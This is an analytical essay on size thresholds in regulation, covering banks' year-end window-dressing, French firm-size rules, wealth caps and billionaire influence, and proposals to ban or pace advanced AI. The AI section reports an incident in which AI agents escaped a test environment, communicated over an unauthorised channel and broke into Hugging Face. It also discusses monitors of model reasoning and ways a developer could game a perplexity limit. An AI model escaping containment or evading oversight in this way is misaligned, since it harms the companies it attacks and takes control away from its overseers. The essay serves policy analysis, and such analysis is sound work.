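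New clusters of banks appeared below $100 billion and, less clearly, below $250 billion. This fits the rules, since a bank faces new kinds of requirements at $100 billion but mostly stricter versions of existing ones at $250 billion. Banks still crossed both thresholds. Five grew past $100 billion after the change, compared with four before it, but these numbers are too small to show much, and inflation and pandemic-era deposits were also increasing banks' assets at the time.

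### The largest banks in December

French firms that stop at 49 employees stay small all year. The world's largest banks have found they can respond to a threshold more cheaply by shrinking for a few days in December and growing again in January, which regulators call window-dressing. They can do this because much of the score that determines their capital surcharge depends on their balance sheets on the last day of the financial year.

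Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, studied 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to 2022. Because a year-end fall in derivatives could have causes besides the surcharge, such as holidays or other reporting deadlines, they compared banks whose scores were close to a threshold with banks further away, before and after the surcharge took effect in 2016. The two groups behaved in broadly the same way until then, but afterwards the banks near a threshold cut their derivatives at year-end significantly more.

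Naylor and colleagues attributed about €30 trillion of the year-end fall to the surcharge, around half of the total and 5 per cent of the world market. This is the face value of the contracts, which is far more than the money at stake. Still, derivatives contribute less than 7 per cent of a bank's score. The evidence for repos, which are short-term loans secured on bonds, was weaker.

An earlier study that Naylor and colleagues cite estimated that up to 13 EU banks had lower capital requirements between 2014 and 2020 because of such year-end reductions, and that three of them avoided the surcharge altogether. The Financial Services Forum's *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing* disputes the evidence for American banks, arguing that data from 2018 to 2023 do not clearly show systematic window-dressing. The Forum represents the banks subject to the surcharge. However, the Federal Reserve, which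 sets the surcharge, has noticed that American banks' scores tend to cluster just below the thresholds, especially at year-end.

### GE Capital and MetLife

After the financial crisis, Congress allowed FSOC, the council of financial regulators, to place a company that was not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision if its distress could threaten financial stability. FSOC first looked for companies with at least $50 billion in assets that also met one of five other tests, such as heavy short-term borrowing. It then judged each case individually.

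In July 2013, FSOC designated GE Capital, the lending arm of the manufacturer General Electric. GE announced in April 2015 that it would sell most of the business. By June 2016, GE Capital had less than half the assets it had held in 2012, relied much less on short-term borrowing and no longer owned an American bank. FSOC withdrew the designation.

A company evades a rule if it reduces the number that the regulator looks at without reducing the danger the rule addresses. By this test, GE Capital did what the rule was meant to encourage, because its failure would have done much less damage in 2016 than in 2013. GE also had commercial reasons to sell, so the designation may not have been the only cause. Much of the lending continued under new owners. Wells Fargo, which was already large enough to be subject to the bank surcharge, bought businesses with roughly $30 billion in assets. It had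 steadier funding than GE Capital, so the sale probably made the loans safer, but it also added to the size of a very large bank.

Banks that shrink only in December fail the test, since they are just as dangerous for the rest of the year. The French firms are harder to classify. A firm that really has 49 employees is obeying the law, but its staff get no works council, and its decision not to hire a fiftieth person makes nobody safer.

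The insurer MetLife instead sued in January 2015, the month after FSOC designated it. In March 2016, Judge Rosemary Collyer overturned the designation without deciding that MetLife was harmless. She found that FSOC had departed from its own guidance by not assessing how likely MetLife was to get into financial distress, and that it had ignored what the designation would cost the company. The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018, and by that October FSOC had no nonbank financial companies left on its list.

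### Steps and gradual duties

A duty that grows with a firm's size can remove the reason to stop just below a threshold. Suppose each employee after the forty-ninth adds €2,000 a year to a firm's profit, before the cost of regulation. If a rule costs the firm €20,000 a year as soon as it has 50 employees, growing past 49 lowers its profit unless it hires at least ten more people. If the rule instead costs €1,000 a year for each employee above 49, every additional hire still raises profit by €1,000 a year.

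| Employees | Extra profit without the rule | Extra profit with the sudden step | Extra profit with the gradual duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| 50 | €2,000 | −€18,000 | €1,000 |
| 54 | €10,000 | −€10,000 | €5,000 |
| 59 | €20,000 | €0 | €10,000 |
| 69 | €40,000 | €20,000 | €20,000 |

Suppose a firm gains €2,000, before regulatory costs, from each employee it adds beyond 49. If a rule costs €20,000 once a firm reaches 50 employees, a firm with enough work for 54 people would lose €10,000 by hiring the last five, so it stays at 49. If the rule instead costs €1,000 for each employee above 49, the same firm gains €5,000 by hiring them. Either rule costs a firm with 69 employees €20,000. The gradual rule leaves firms a reason to grow only because the cost per employee is smaller than the gain. At €3,000 per employee, no firm would grow past 49.

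Even a moderate gradual duty makes growth less profitable. In France, much of the estimated loss came from the cost per worker above the threshold, which made large firms about 5 per cent smaller. Removing the sudden step would not have recovered that loss. Some duties, such as having an independent audit, cannot increase gradually with a firm's size. Legislators can instead make each of these duties start at a different size, as American regulators did for banks in 2019.

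The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal published in March, would apply the same idea to the largest American banks. Their capital surcharge would rise in steps of a tenth of a percentage point instead of half a point, according to Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026). For a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, crossing a threshold would require $1 billion more capital instead of $5 billion. The package would also reduce the average surcharge from 2.7 to 2.3 per cent.

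### Averages, fixed numbers and discretion

The proposal would also replace many year-end figures with averages over the year. Suppose a bank holds €100 billion of an asset but cuts its holding to €80 billion for the last five days of December. A year-end measurement shows a fall of 20 per cent, while the daily average for the year is still €99.7 billion. The bank could lower the average by 20 per cent only by actually shrinking, for example by holding €80 billion all year.

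Some evidence suggests that averaging works. Naylor and colleagues cite a comparison of banks under a different rule, which limits borrowing relative to capital. EU banks could report their position at the end of each quarter, while some other countries required daily averages. The EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-ends significantly more than banks elsewhere.

Because averages require more data, the Federal Reserve proposes daily figures for items that banks can trade quickly and monthly figures for items such as hard-to-value assets. The Basel Committee (2026), which writes the international rules, published its final measures against window-dressing in October. On 1 December, the Federal Reserve was still preparing to complete its rule, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

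The international rules also let supervisors use their judgement to move a bank into a higher band than its score implies. Naylor and colleagues found that banks just above a threshold cut their derivatives less in December than those just below, and suggested that the banks above may expect supervisors to move them back up if their scores fall below it. If so, supervisors' discretion discourages window-dressing even when they rarely use it.

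The MetLife case shows the drawback of relying on discretion. A regulator has to defend each decision with evidence, and a large company can afford to challenge it for years. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* notes that asset thresholds are objective and transparent, though a single yes-or-no test can distort what banks do. Zywicki (2026), in *Regulatory Tripwires*, argues that badly set thresholds can replace regulators' reasoning about risk instead of supporting it. Inflation also makes a fixed-dollar threshold stricter over time. At 3 per cent inflation, a $500 million threshold is worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years. EconoTimes reports that the Federal Reserve is considering adjusting its fixed-dollar thresholds every five years.

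### What this implies for AI developers

It is too early to measure how AI developers respond to thresholds the way Garicano and colleagues did for French firms. The first of the three state laws took effect only in January 2026. There are also few developers to compare. The Cleveland Fed had the same problem with banks and could not study the $700 billion threshold because only six were near it. Developers just below the EU's compute threshold, who matter most for such a study, don't have to notify anyone. Even a model slightly below a threshold would not prove avoidance, because developers also build smaller models to save on running costs.

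The French results suggest that a revenue threshold might mainly affect developers that expect to stay close to it. Suppose the extra duties above $500 million in revenue cost $5 million a year, and a developer keeps 10 per cent of its revenue as profit. Growing from $499 million to $549 million would add $5 million in profit, just enough to cover the duties. A developer that expected to stop growing there might delay a contract until the next year, but one on its way to $1 billion would have little reason to wait. The leading companies are therefore unlikely to stay small to avoid these laws.

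Training compute is a running total, so a developer can't reduce it for a few days as a bank can with its derivatives. But a developer can stay below a compute threshold and still build a very capable model. The result resembles GE Capital's sales if staying below the threshold makes the model less dangerous, and a bank's December balance sheet if the model is just as dangerous. An official who looks only at compute can't tell which has happened. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to change the quantity a threshold is based on, as well as its level.

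## Should the power of individual people be capped?

The size rules for banks, online platforms and AI developers do not apply to individuals, however rich they are. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns of Utrecht University defends limitarianism, the view that nobody should have more money than they need to flourish fully. This limit would be a cap if a state enforced it, whereas an ordinary tax on the rich is closer to a trigger.

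### Two arguments for a limit on wealth

Robeyns (2017), in *Having Too Much*, calls whatever a person has above the limit "surplus money". Her argument from political equality has roughly these steps:

1. Citizens of a democracy should have an equal say in its decisions.
2. Rich people can turn surplus money into political power at almost no cost to their own well-being.
3. Laws on campaign money, lobbying and the media can weaken this effect but cannot remove it.
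4. So anyone who values political equality has a reason to oppose surplus money.

For the second step, Robeyns borrows four mechanisms from the philosopher Thomas Christiano. Rich people fund politicians, who then want to please them. Candidates need donors to run, so donors influence who appears on the ballot. Rich people can also buy newspapers and pay for lobbyists and think tanks. The owners of large firms can threaten to move production abroad if a government adopts a law they dislike.

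Robeyns's second argument is based on unmet needs. She gives people's claim to their surplus money no moral weight because that money adds nothing to their flourishing, while governments could use it to help others. The argument applies only if many people live in extreme poverty, many are badly deprived in other ways, or the world faces urgent shared problems such as climate change. Robeyns thinks all three are true today. She asks for less than the philosopher Peter Singer, whom many readers take to demand that people give up holidays and piano lessons too.

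To decide who is rich, Robeyns takes a household's income and adds the yearly payment it could get by exchanging all its assets for an annuity. She then subtracts taxes and the costs of earning an income, and adjusts for household size and for needs such as those of a disabled person. Suppose someone who lives alone earns €120,000, owns shares that would buy an annuity of €150,000 a year, and pays €60,000 in tax. Their total is €210,000. If the limit were €200,000, a figure Robeyns uses only as an illustration, €10,000 would be surplus. Donations to political campaigns do not lower the total, because donors still decide what the money supports.

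In her 2024 book *Limitarianism*, Robeyns suggests that states should aim for a society in which nobody's wealth exceeds about €10 million. She also thinks people in countries with good public pensions should regard about €1 million as enough for themselves.

Her two arguments may lead to different limits. A farmer whose land is worth €12 million has more than anyone needs but very little influence over a national government. Political equality depends on how much more some people can spend than others, and that argument alone might justify a limit of €100 million or €1 billion.

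### Does policy follow the wishes of the rich?

The best-known evidence that people with higher incomes have more influence over government policy comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 national survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about whether Americans favoured a particular policy change, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each change, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile, who earn more than 90% of the population, and recorded which interest groups were for or against it.

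The numbers below measure how strongly each group's preferences were related to whether a policy was adopted, first for each group alone and then with all three in the same calculation.

| | Alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income Americans | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Americans at the 90th percentile | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence. Some newspapers went further and called the United States an oligarchy.

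Rich and middle-income Americans mostly want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence. Bashir (2015) tested the method on artificial data. When he set the middle group's true influence at about 0.4, more than half that of the rich, the method still estimated it at practically zero in over 20 per cent of trials. He also pointed out that all three groups together explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in what the government did.

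Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, analysed the same policies more simply. Majorities of rich and middle-income Americans agreed on 89.6 per cent of them. Of the 185 on which they disagreed, the rich got their way on 98 and the middle on 87. Changes that only the rich favoured were adopted 37 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for changes that only the middle favoured. When the rich won, policy did not always move to the right. For example, most of the rich supported access to the abortion pill RU-486, most middle-income Americans opposed it, and the government allowed it.

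Gilens reported in 2005 that when income groups differed in their support for a policy, the outcome was virtually unrelated to what poor and middle-income people wanted. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) argues that looking only at policies on which the groups differed produced a Simpson's paradox. In this paradox, a relationship that exists within each of several groups disappears in the combined data. The invented figures below show how this can happen.

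| Support among the middle | Adopted when the rich are keener | Adopted when the rich are less keen | Adopted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | no cases | 30% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 70% | no cases | 30% | 30% |

Within each of the two groups of policies, those with more support from the middle are adopted more often, even though the last column shows no such pattern. This doesn't prove that politicians listen to the middle, because support among the rich could be rising too. But it does show that a flat line is weak evidence that politicians ignore the middle.

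The dispute continues. Jarron Bowman (2020) tested many definitions of disagreement and policy change, and found that the wishes of wealthy people significantly affected outcomes, while those of middle-income and poor people did not have the same effect. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2023) compared about 3,000 policy proposals in 30 European countries with what governments did over the next five years. On average, the outcome matched the wishes of 57.1 per cent of people in the top fifth by income, 55.1 per cent of those in the middle and 53.7 per cent of those in the bottom fifth. The gap is small, but it appeared in almost every country and in 92 per cent of years.

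This research suggests that people with high incomes have a modest advantage. It provides little evidence about billionaires, Robeyns's main targets, because people at the 90th percentile of income are much less rich, and ordinary surveys reach too few billionaires to measure their opinions.

### Billionaires in elections

Three hundred billionaires and their close relatives gave more than $3 billion in the 2024 federal elections, or 19 per cent of all contributions, according to a New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *Billionaires Are Swaying Elections Everywhere* (2026). Their share was 0.3 per cent before the Supreme Court lifted many of the limits on campaign money in 2010. Elon Musk alone gave over $278 million, according to Americans for Tax Fairness (2025), which campaigns for higher taxes on the rich. After the election, President Trump gave him a large role in cutting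 the federal government.

Spending is evidence that someone tried to gain power, but not of how well it worked, since donors may back candidates who would have won anyway. Billionaires worked together to keep Zohran Mamdani from becoming mayor of New York, and failed. In an interview on SCETV, the reporter Beth Reinhard cited that election and the protests against Musk's spending on a judicial race in Wisconsin as signs that billionaires' influence has limits.

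The rapid rise in billionaires' campaign giving after 2010 raises another problem for Robeyns. America had plenty of billionaires before the ruling, but they gave little. Legal limits on campaign money seem to have restrained at least this form of influence without limiting anyone's wealth.

### California's billionaire tax

In November 2026, Californians rejected Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5 per cent on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. 52 per cent voted against it, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*. Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans the state from introducing new taxes on people's financial assets. Only another popular vote could remove the ban.

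Ynetnews' *The 'Avengers' won* reports that about 80 donors gave more than $333 million to the main group opposing the tax. Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave $102 million, or 0.04 per cent of his fortune of about $260 billion, which is equivalent to $39 for someone with $100,000. The tax would have cost him about $13 billion if he had not moved to Nevada before the residency cutoff. These sums illustrate Robeyns's claim that political spending costs the very rich almost nothing.

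Opponents outspent supporters by ten to one. They also had the backing of Governor Gavin Newsom and the state's main teachers' union, who often support higher taxes on the rich but opposed this one. Supporters expected the tax to raise $100 billion over five years, mostly for healthcare, but a Stanford study put the figure at about $30 billion. The study also estimated, according to CBS News, that billionaires who had already left had taken about $540 billion with them, or 30 per cent of all billionaire wealth in the state. Newsom preferred a national tax, which people could not escape by moving to Nevada. Similarly, when American states capped the size of companies, businesses went to New Jersey instead.

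Taxes on high incomes did better in 2026. Washington state voters kept a 9.9 per cent tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado voters approved higher rates for high earners. The legislatures of Hawaii, Maine and Rhode Island also passed new taxes on incomes above $1 million. In June 2025, the French Senate rejected a 2 per cent minimum tax on fortunes above €100 million. That November, 78 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a 50 per cent tax on inheritances above 50 million francs.

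None of these measures was a cap. After paying California's tax, Brin would still have had about $247 billion.

### Property and desert

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the classic argument against limits of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a society that divides its money in whatever way the reader thinks fair. A million people each choose to pay 25 cents to watch the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. They were entitled to the money they spent, and nobody forced them to spend it on him. Nozick argued that the state would have to interfere continually with people's free choices to keep anyone below a limit.

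The economist Greg Mankiw defends large fortunes differently, arguing that the rich deserve them. Robeyns answers that the argument from unmet needs applies equally whether a fortune came from a brilliant invention, frugal grandparents or a cartel. In her 2024 book she adds that nobody deserves so much, because every fortune depends on luck and on other people's work. This argument is a reasonable reply to Mankiw but not to Nozick, who claimed only that the fans could give Chamberlain their money, not that he deserved his talent.

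The argument from political equality provides a better reply to Nozick. The fans agreed to make Chamberlain rich, but people who never bought a ticket did not agree to give him more influence over their laws. This is a stronger reason to limit what he may do with the money than to limit how much he may have.

### Would rules on political money be enough?

Many critics think that states should restrict donations and lobbying instead of capping wealth. The philosopher Dean Machin suggested letting the super-rich choose between a 100 per cent tax on wealth above a limit and the loss of some political rights. Robeyns replies that the super-rich exert much of their influence outside formal politics. A billionaire who gave up the right to vote could still fund a think tank or phone a minister they know from school.

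California partly supports her reply. A ban on large donations would have prevented much of the advertising against the tax, but billionaires could still have threatened to leave, and that threat worried Newsom.

The European evidence is less helpful to either side. Persson and Sundell found no sign that high earners' advantage was smaller in countries with stricter campaign rules, but they measured only whether parties had to disclose donations, not whether donations were limited by law. They also found no link with income inequality, although Robeyns's argument gives reason to expect one. Their data don't cover extreme wealth, so they can't settle the matter.

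A cap on wealth would not produce full political equality either, as *Assessing Non-intrinsic Limitarianism* objects. A famous actor or the leader of a large trade union would still have far more influence than most people. Robeyns needs to show only that a cap would reduce political inequality enough to outweigh its disadvantages, but her argument then depends on how large those disadvantages are.

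### Lost effort and investment

One drawback of a cap is that people have less reason to earn money they can't keep. Robeyns reports a consensus among public economists that a top tax rate of about 70 per cent raises the most revenue. Suppose a surgeon would earn another €100,000 at that rate, but nothing extra at 100 per cent. The 70 per cent rate would then raise €70,000 more for people in need than the cap would.

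Robeyns accepts that this is a serious objection, and her two arguments lead to different responses. If meeting unmet needs matters more, the state should set the tax rate that raises the most money, even if some people stay rich. It should keep the cap and accept the lost revenue if political equality matters more. She adds that people also work for honour, enjoyment and the challenge, and that a different culture could strengthen these motives.

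A limit on wealth, rather than income, would also force founders to sell most of their shares. If no individual could hold more than €10 million, the buyers would mostly be pension funds, employees or the state. A few fund managers might then have more power over companies than any founder has now.

### Founders who can outvote everyone else

Some people's power over a company far exceeds their share of it, because their shares carry extra votes. If a founder's shares have ten votes each and all the others have one, a founder with a fraction *s* of the shares has this fraction of the votes:

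founder's votes = 10*s* / (10*s* + (1 − *s*))

The founder has a majority of the votes once *s* exceeds one-eleventh, or about 9.1 per cent. Mark Zuckerberg held about 13 per cent of Meta's shares in 2025, which by this formula gives him 60 per cent of the votes. He actually had about 61 per cent, enough to keep the board even if every other shareholder voted to replace it.

Brin and his co-founder Larry Page together held just over half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2025. Musk controls SpaceX, which took over his AI company xAI in 2026. By contrast, OpenAI gave a non-profit foundation the power to appoint its board, and Anthropic gave the power to elect most of its directors to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company.

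In *AI poses unprecedented threats*, Sanders asks whether Americans are comfortable with a handful of extremely rich men shaping the future through AI without democratic oversight. Defenders of giving founders extra votes answer that the votes let a founder pursue a project for years without pleasing impatient investors, and that shareholders knew the terms when they bought. A founder in full control could also delay a dangerous product that investors wanted to sell. But the company's users and neighbours never accepted the voting terms, and they depend on the founder's judgement whether the product is delayed or sold.

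Taxing wealth would do little about this kind of power. If Zuckerberg sold 5 per cent of his shares to pay a tax like California's, his voting power would fall from 60 per cent to about 58.5. A law that gave every share one vote would reduce it to 13 per cent without taking any of his money. Legislators could also make extra votes expire some years after a company joins the stock market. People can also have power over a company without owning shares. Sam Altman held no direct stake in OpenAI in 2023, when its employees forced the board to take him back.

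### One person with thousands of AI agents

In the past, anyone who wanted a thousand people to work for them had to pay a thousand salaries and persuade the staff to cooperate. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, could remove both obstacles. If an agent cost $1 an hour to run, a thousand of them running nonstop for a year would cost $8.76 million, which someone below Robeyns's limit of €10 million could just afford. At 10 cents an hour, the same money would pay for ten thousand. Any fixed limit on wealth would therefore restrain this kind of power less as agents became cheaper. Agents that obeyed every order could also help one person seize control of a state.

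The number of agents a person runs would be a poor basis for a cap, because a thousand agents that check spelling matter less than one that breaks into a bank. The computing power used to run them would be a somewhat better basis, and the companies that rent it out can measure it. But people could rent from several companies or under other names, much as some French firms may have split in two to stay below 50 employees. Instead of a cap, a threshold could trigger a duty, such as requiring those companies to identify very large customers and report them to a regulator. This would be easier to enforce and would do less harm to a scientist with a good reason to run ten thousand agents. It would miss anyone who controls a company with its own data centres, as Zuckerberg and Musk do.

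## Should AI above some level of capability be forbidden or only supervised?

A duty to report the people who rent the most computing power would not limit how capable AI becomes. In the autumn of 2026, politicians and the heads of AI companies proposed limits on capability. Many of them had in mind a July incident in which AI agents at OpenAI got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI safety, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the break-in, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

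### A permanent ban and a conditional one

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the destruction of any that already existed. Developers of other advanced AI would have to stop work until the department had written safety rules, and would then need federal approval before deploying a system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The newspaper gave the bill little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, but reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported it.

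The Act's ban has no end date and would last until Congress repealed it. An earlier statement, published in October 2025 by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. That prohibition would lapse once both conditions were met. But the statement did not set out how to measure either one, so a few dissenting scientists or a badly worded opinion poll could prolong disagreement for years over whether they had been met.

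### Which existing systems would a ban cover?

In an early September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar gave two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers any system that can "match or exceed" human thinking in many different fields, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

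The sponsors described the comparison with people more narrowly in a press release introducing the bill, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

| Wording | What the AI has to do | Across what range | Does it cover the leading models of late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors' summary, early September | Match or exceed human performance | A broad range of domains or tasks | Very probably |
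| Sponsors' press release, 23 September | Exceed human performance | Most domains | Yes if "human" means a typical adult, probably not if it means the best specialist |
| 2025 statement | Significantly outperform all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | No |

Most adults can't write a computer program, translate Finnish or find a fracture on an X-ray. A system that does all three reasonably well outperforms the typical adult in those domains, and the leading models do far more. Claude writes over 80 per cent of the code that goes into Anthropic's own systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Under the early September wording, the department would probably have to supervise the destruction of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which hundreds of millions of people use. A chess program would be exempt because it outperforms people in only one domain.

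Sanders and Casar almost certainly didn't mean this, because their separate pause on advanced AI would be pointless if the ban already covered all of it. Comparing AI with the best specialist in each field would fit their aim better. Leading models still fall short of that standard at some tasks. For example, Amodei thinks they cannot yet build their own successors without human help.

A strict standard, by contrast, could miss dangerous systems. The prohibition in the 2025 statement covers systems that outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks, so it might never apply to one that writes mediocre fiction but is unbeatable at hacking, persuasion and weapons design.

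Defining superintelligence by its ability to disempower humanity would cover that system. This definition describes the danger itself instead of a proxy for it, but nobody can directly test for that ability. Developers can check whether a model breaks into a simulated network or hides its intentions from a monitor, but they must then estimate what it could do in the real world. What it could do also depends on circumstances such as how many copies of the model are running and whether they can reach the internet.

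Timing is an even bigger problem. If a system could overthrow the government, a government department might not be able to destroy it. So officials would have to act before the capability existed, based on a forecast, and companies would challenge those forecasts in court as MetLife challenged FSOC's. This may be the best argument for the Act's pause, which does not require anyone to identify superintelligence first.

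### OpenAI's limit relative to people

OpenAI wants to keep building smarter AI, but with a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The company would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future by building it. Its most surprising claim is that the limit would be necessary even if AI were "perfectly aligned", meaning that its goals matched what people want. The reasoning seems to go like this:

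1. People can control an AI system only if they understand it well enough to notice its mistakes and correct them.
2. People could not understand an AI system vastly more capable than they are.
3. So they could not control such a system, even if it were perfectly aligned.
4. People should stay in control of their future.
5. So there should be a limit on how far AI exceeds people.

OpenAI is more cautious than this, since it says only that such a system *may* be beyond control.

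People often control things they don't understand. A patient can refuse an operation without knowing any surgery, and a minister can dismiss an economist whose equations she can't follow. A veto takes little more than the power to refuse and some way to judge results. That works for a bridge, because anyone can see whether it stands, but it works badly for a thirty-year economic plan, because the results come too late to refuse it. The opening premise is therefore most plausible for large decisions with slow or irreversible effects.

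The claim that people could not understand such a system is less certain. The AI could explain itself, and weaker systems that people trust could check the explanation. Mathematicians already use simple programs to check proofs that are too long for anyone to read. But no such program exists for advice on how to run a country, and OpenAI's models have become harder to monitor.

The step to a perfectly aligned system is the hardest to defend, because if people want to stay in control, a system that wanted what they want would stop when told to. One reply is that nobody could verify that the system was perfectly aligned. This is a good reason for caution, but it concerns AI that might be misaligned. A better reply is that people would not know what to tell the system. A child whose brilliant, devoted guardian obeys every order is formally in command, but the guardian settles almost everything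 by choosing which options to mention.

Pettit would object to the child's position because the child's life depends on the guardian's good will, but someone who cares only about how well people live may see nothing wrong with it. OpenAI's argument therefore relies on something close to the republican idea of freedom, and people who reject that idea have little reason to limit an AI they know to be perfectly aligned.

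OpenAI would let the limit rise as confidence in alignment techniques grows. This fits poorly with the argument that even perfect alignment is not enough for control. If that is so, better alignment alone is no reason to allow more capability, though better understanding would be. OpenAI's demand that developers show they can monitor their models before they pass the first threshold fits the argument much better.

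### How perplexity works

OpenAI suggests measuring capability mainly by perplexity, alongside other tests. The company's chief scientist had made the case on 22 November: Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that the main source of AI's intelligence is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how well it does so on text it has not seen. For each token, testers record the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over *n* tokens,

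log-perplexity = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p<sub>n</sub>*) / *n*

and perplexity is *e* raised to that number. Lower is better. Suppose two models predict the same four tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.03 | 2.8 |
| Newer model | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 2.1 |

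On average, the older model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens, and the newer one as if it were choosing among 2.1.

OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. After OpenAI upgraded to a model at about 0.76, its systems began to answer long-standing questions in mathematics one after another. The change looks small in terms of probability, with the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token rising from 37 per cent at 0.99 to 47 per cent at 0.76.

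According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear between scores of 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them. He wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will go below until they can monitor AI better. His example of a sufficient improvement is a successor to the programs that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He has not proposed a first limit or a date, and according to the International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he has not settled who would verify that a developer's monitoring had improved enough.

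A clear advantage of limiting perplexity rather than training compute is that the limit stays equally strict when training becomes more efficient. If researchers find a way to get the same model with a tenth of the compute, a limit in FLOP becomes ten times looser in practice. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a great many such discoveries as soon as 2027. Developers can also monitor perplexity during training and stop before they reach the limit.

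### What perplexity misses

Different laboratories' log-perplexity scores are hard to compare, partly because developers cut text into tokens differently. Suppose one laboratory's model cuts a passage into 100 tokens and gets a log-perplexity of 0.8 per token. Another laboratory's model predicts the whole passage equally well but cuts it into 80 tokens. Its score is 0.8 × 100 / 80 = 1.0, and since higher scores are worse, it looks much weaker. Testers can correct for this by measuring log-perplexity per character.

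Differences in training data are harder to correct. A model trained on more code will predict code better, whatever its general ability. Other companies also can't test their models on OpenAI's private code unless OpenAI shares it, and they could then train on it. A public authority would probably need its own secret test set.

Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki admitting a more serious limitation of perplexity. Letting a model reason at length before it answers greatly increases what it can do but does not change its perplexity. OpenAI's own figures show this effect. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out that scores hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI built its first reasoning models in those years, so a limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

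In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The best of these models gained 13.3 points a year on an index that combines many tests of capability, while models with the same perplexity gained 6.9, or 52 per cent as much. If leading private models behave in the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially if a cap pushed developers to put all their effort into the later stages of training, which would make the cap even less effective.

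Companies could also cheat by making a model's score worse. Ivanov imagines a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text that contains a Z, although it could be extremely capable. That trick would be caught, but a developer might find subtler ones.

Perplexity alone also cannot express a limit relative to people. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models. By this measure, AI had already passed human level by then, though even the best models could not reliably carry out a long task by themselves. OpenAI would have to use other tests to decide which perplexity corresponds to "too far beyond people", so the limit would depend mostly on those tests.

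### Amodei's speed limit

The chief executive of Anthropic wants supervision without a fixed ceiling. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident could take over computers across the internet. His November essay turned these worries into an outline for legislation, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises:

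- Companies would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally.
- Independent experts would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
- A new frontier model could not help build its successors for a set period, possibly 60 to 90 days.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

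The power to block a model makes this a permit system, but Amodei aims to let development continue. He would also let states pass stricter laws, and compliance would not protect companies from liability for harm.

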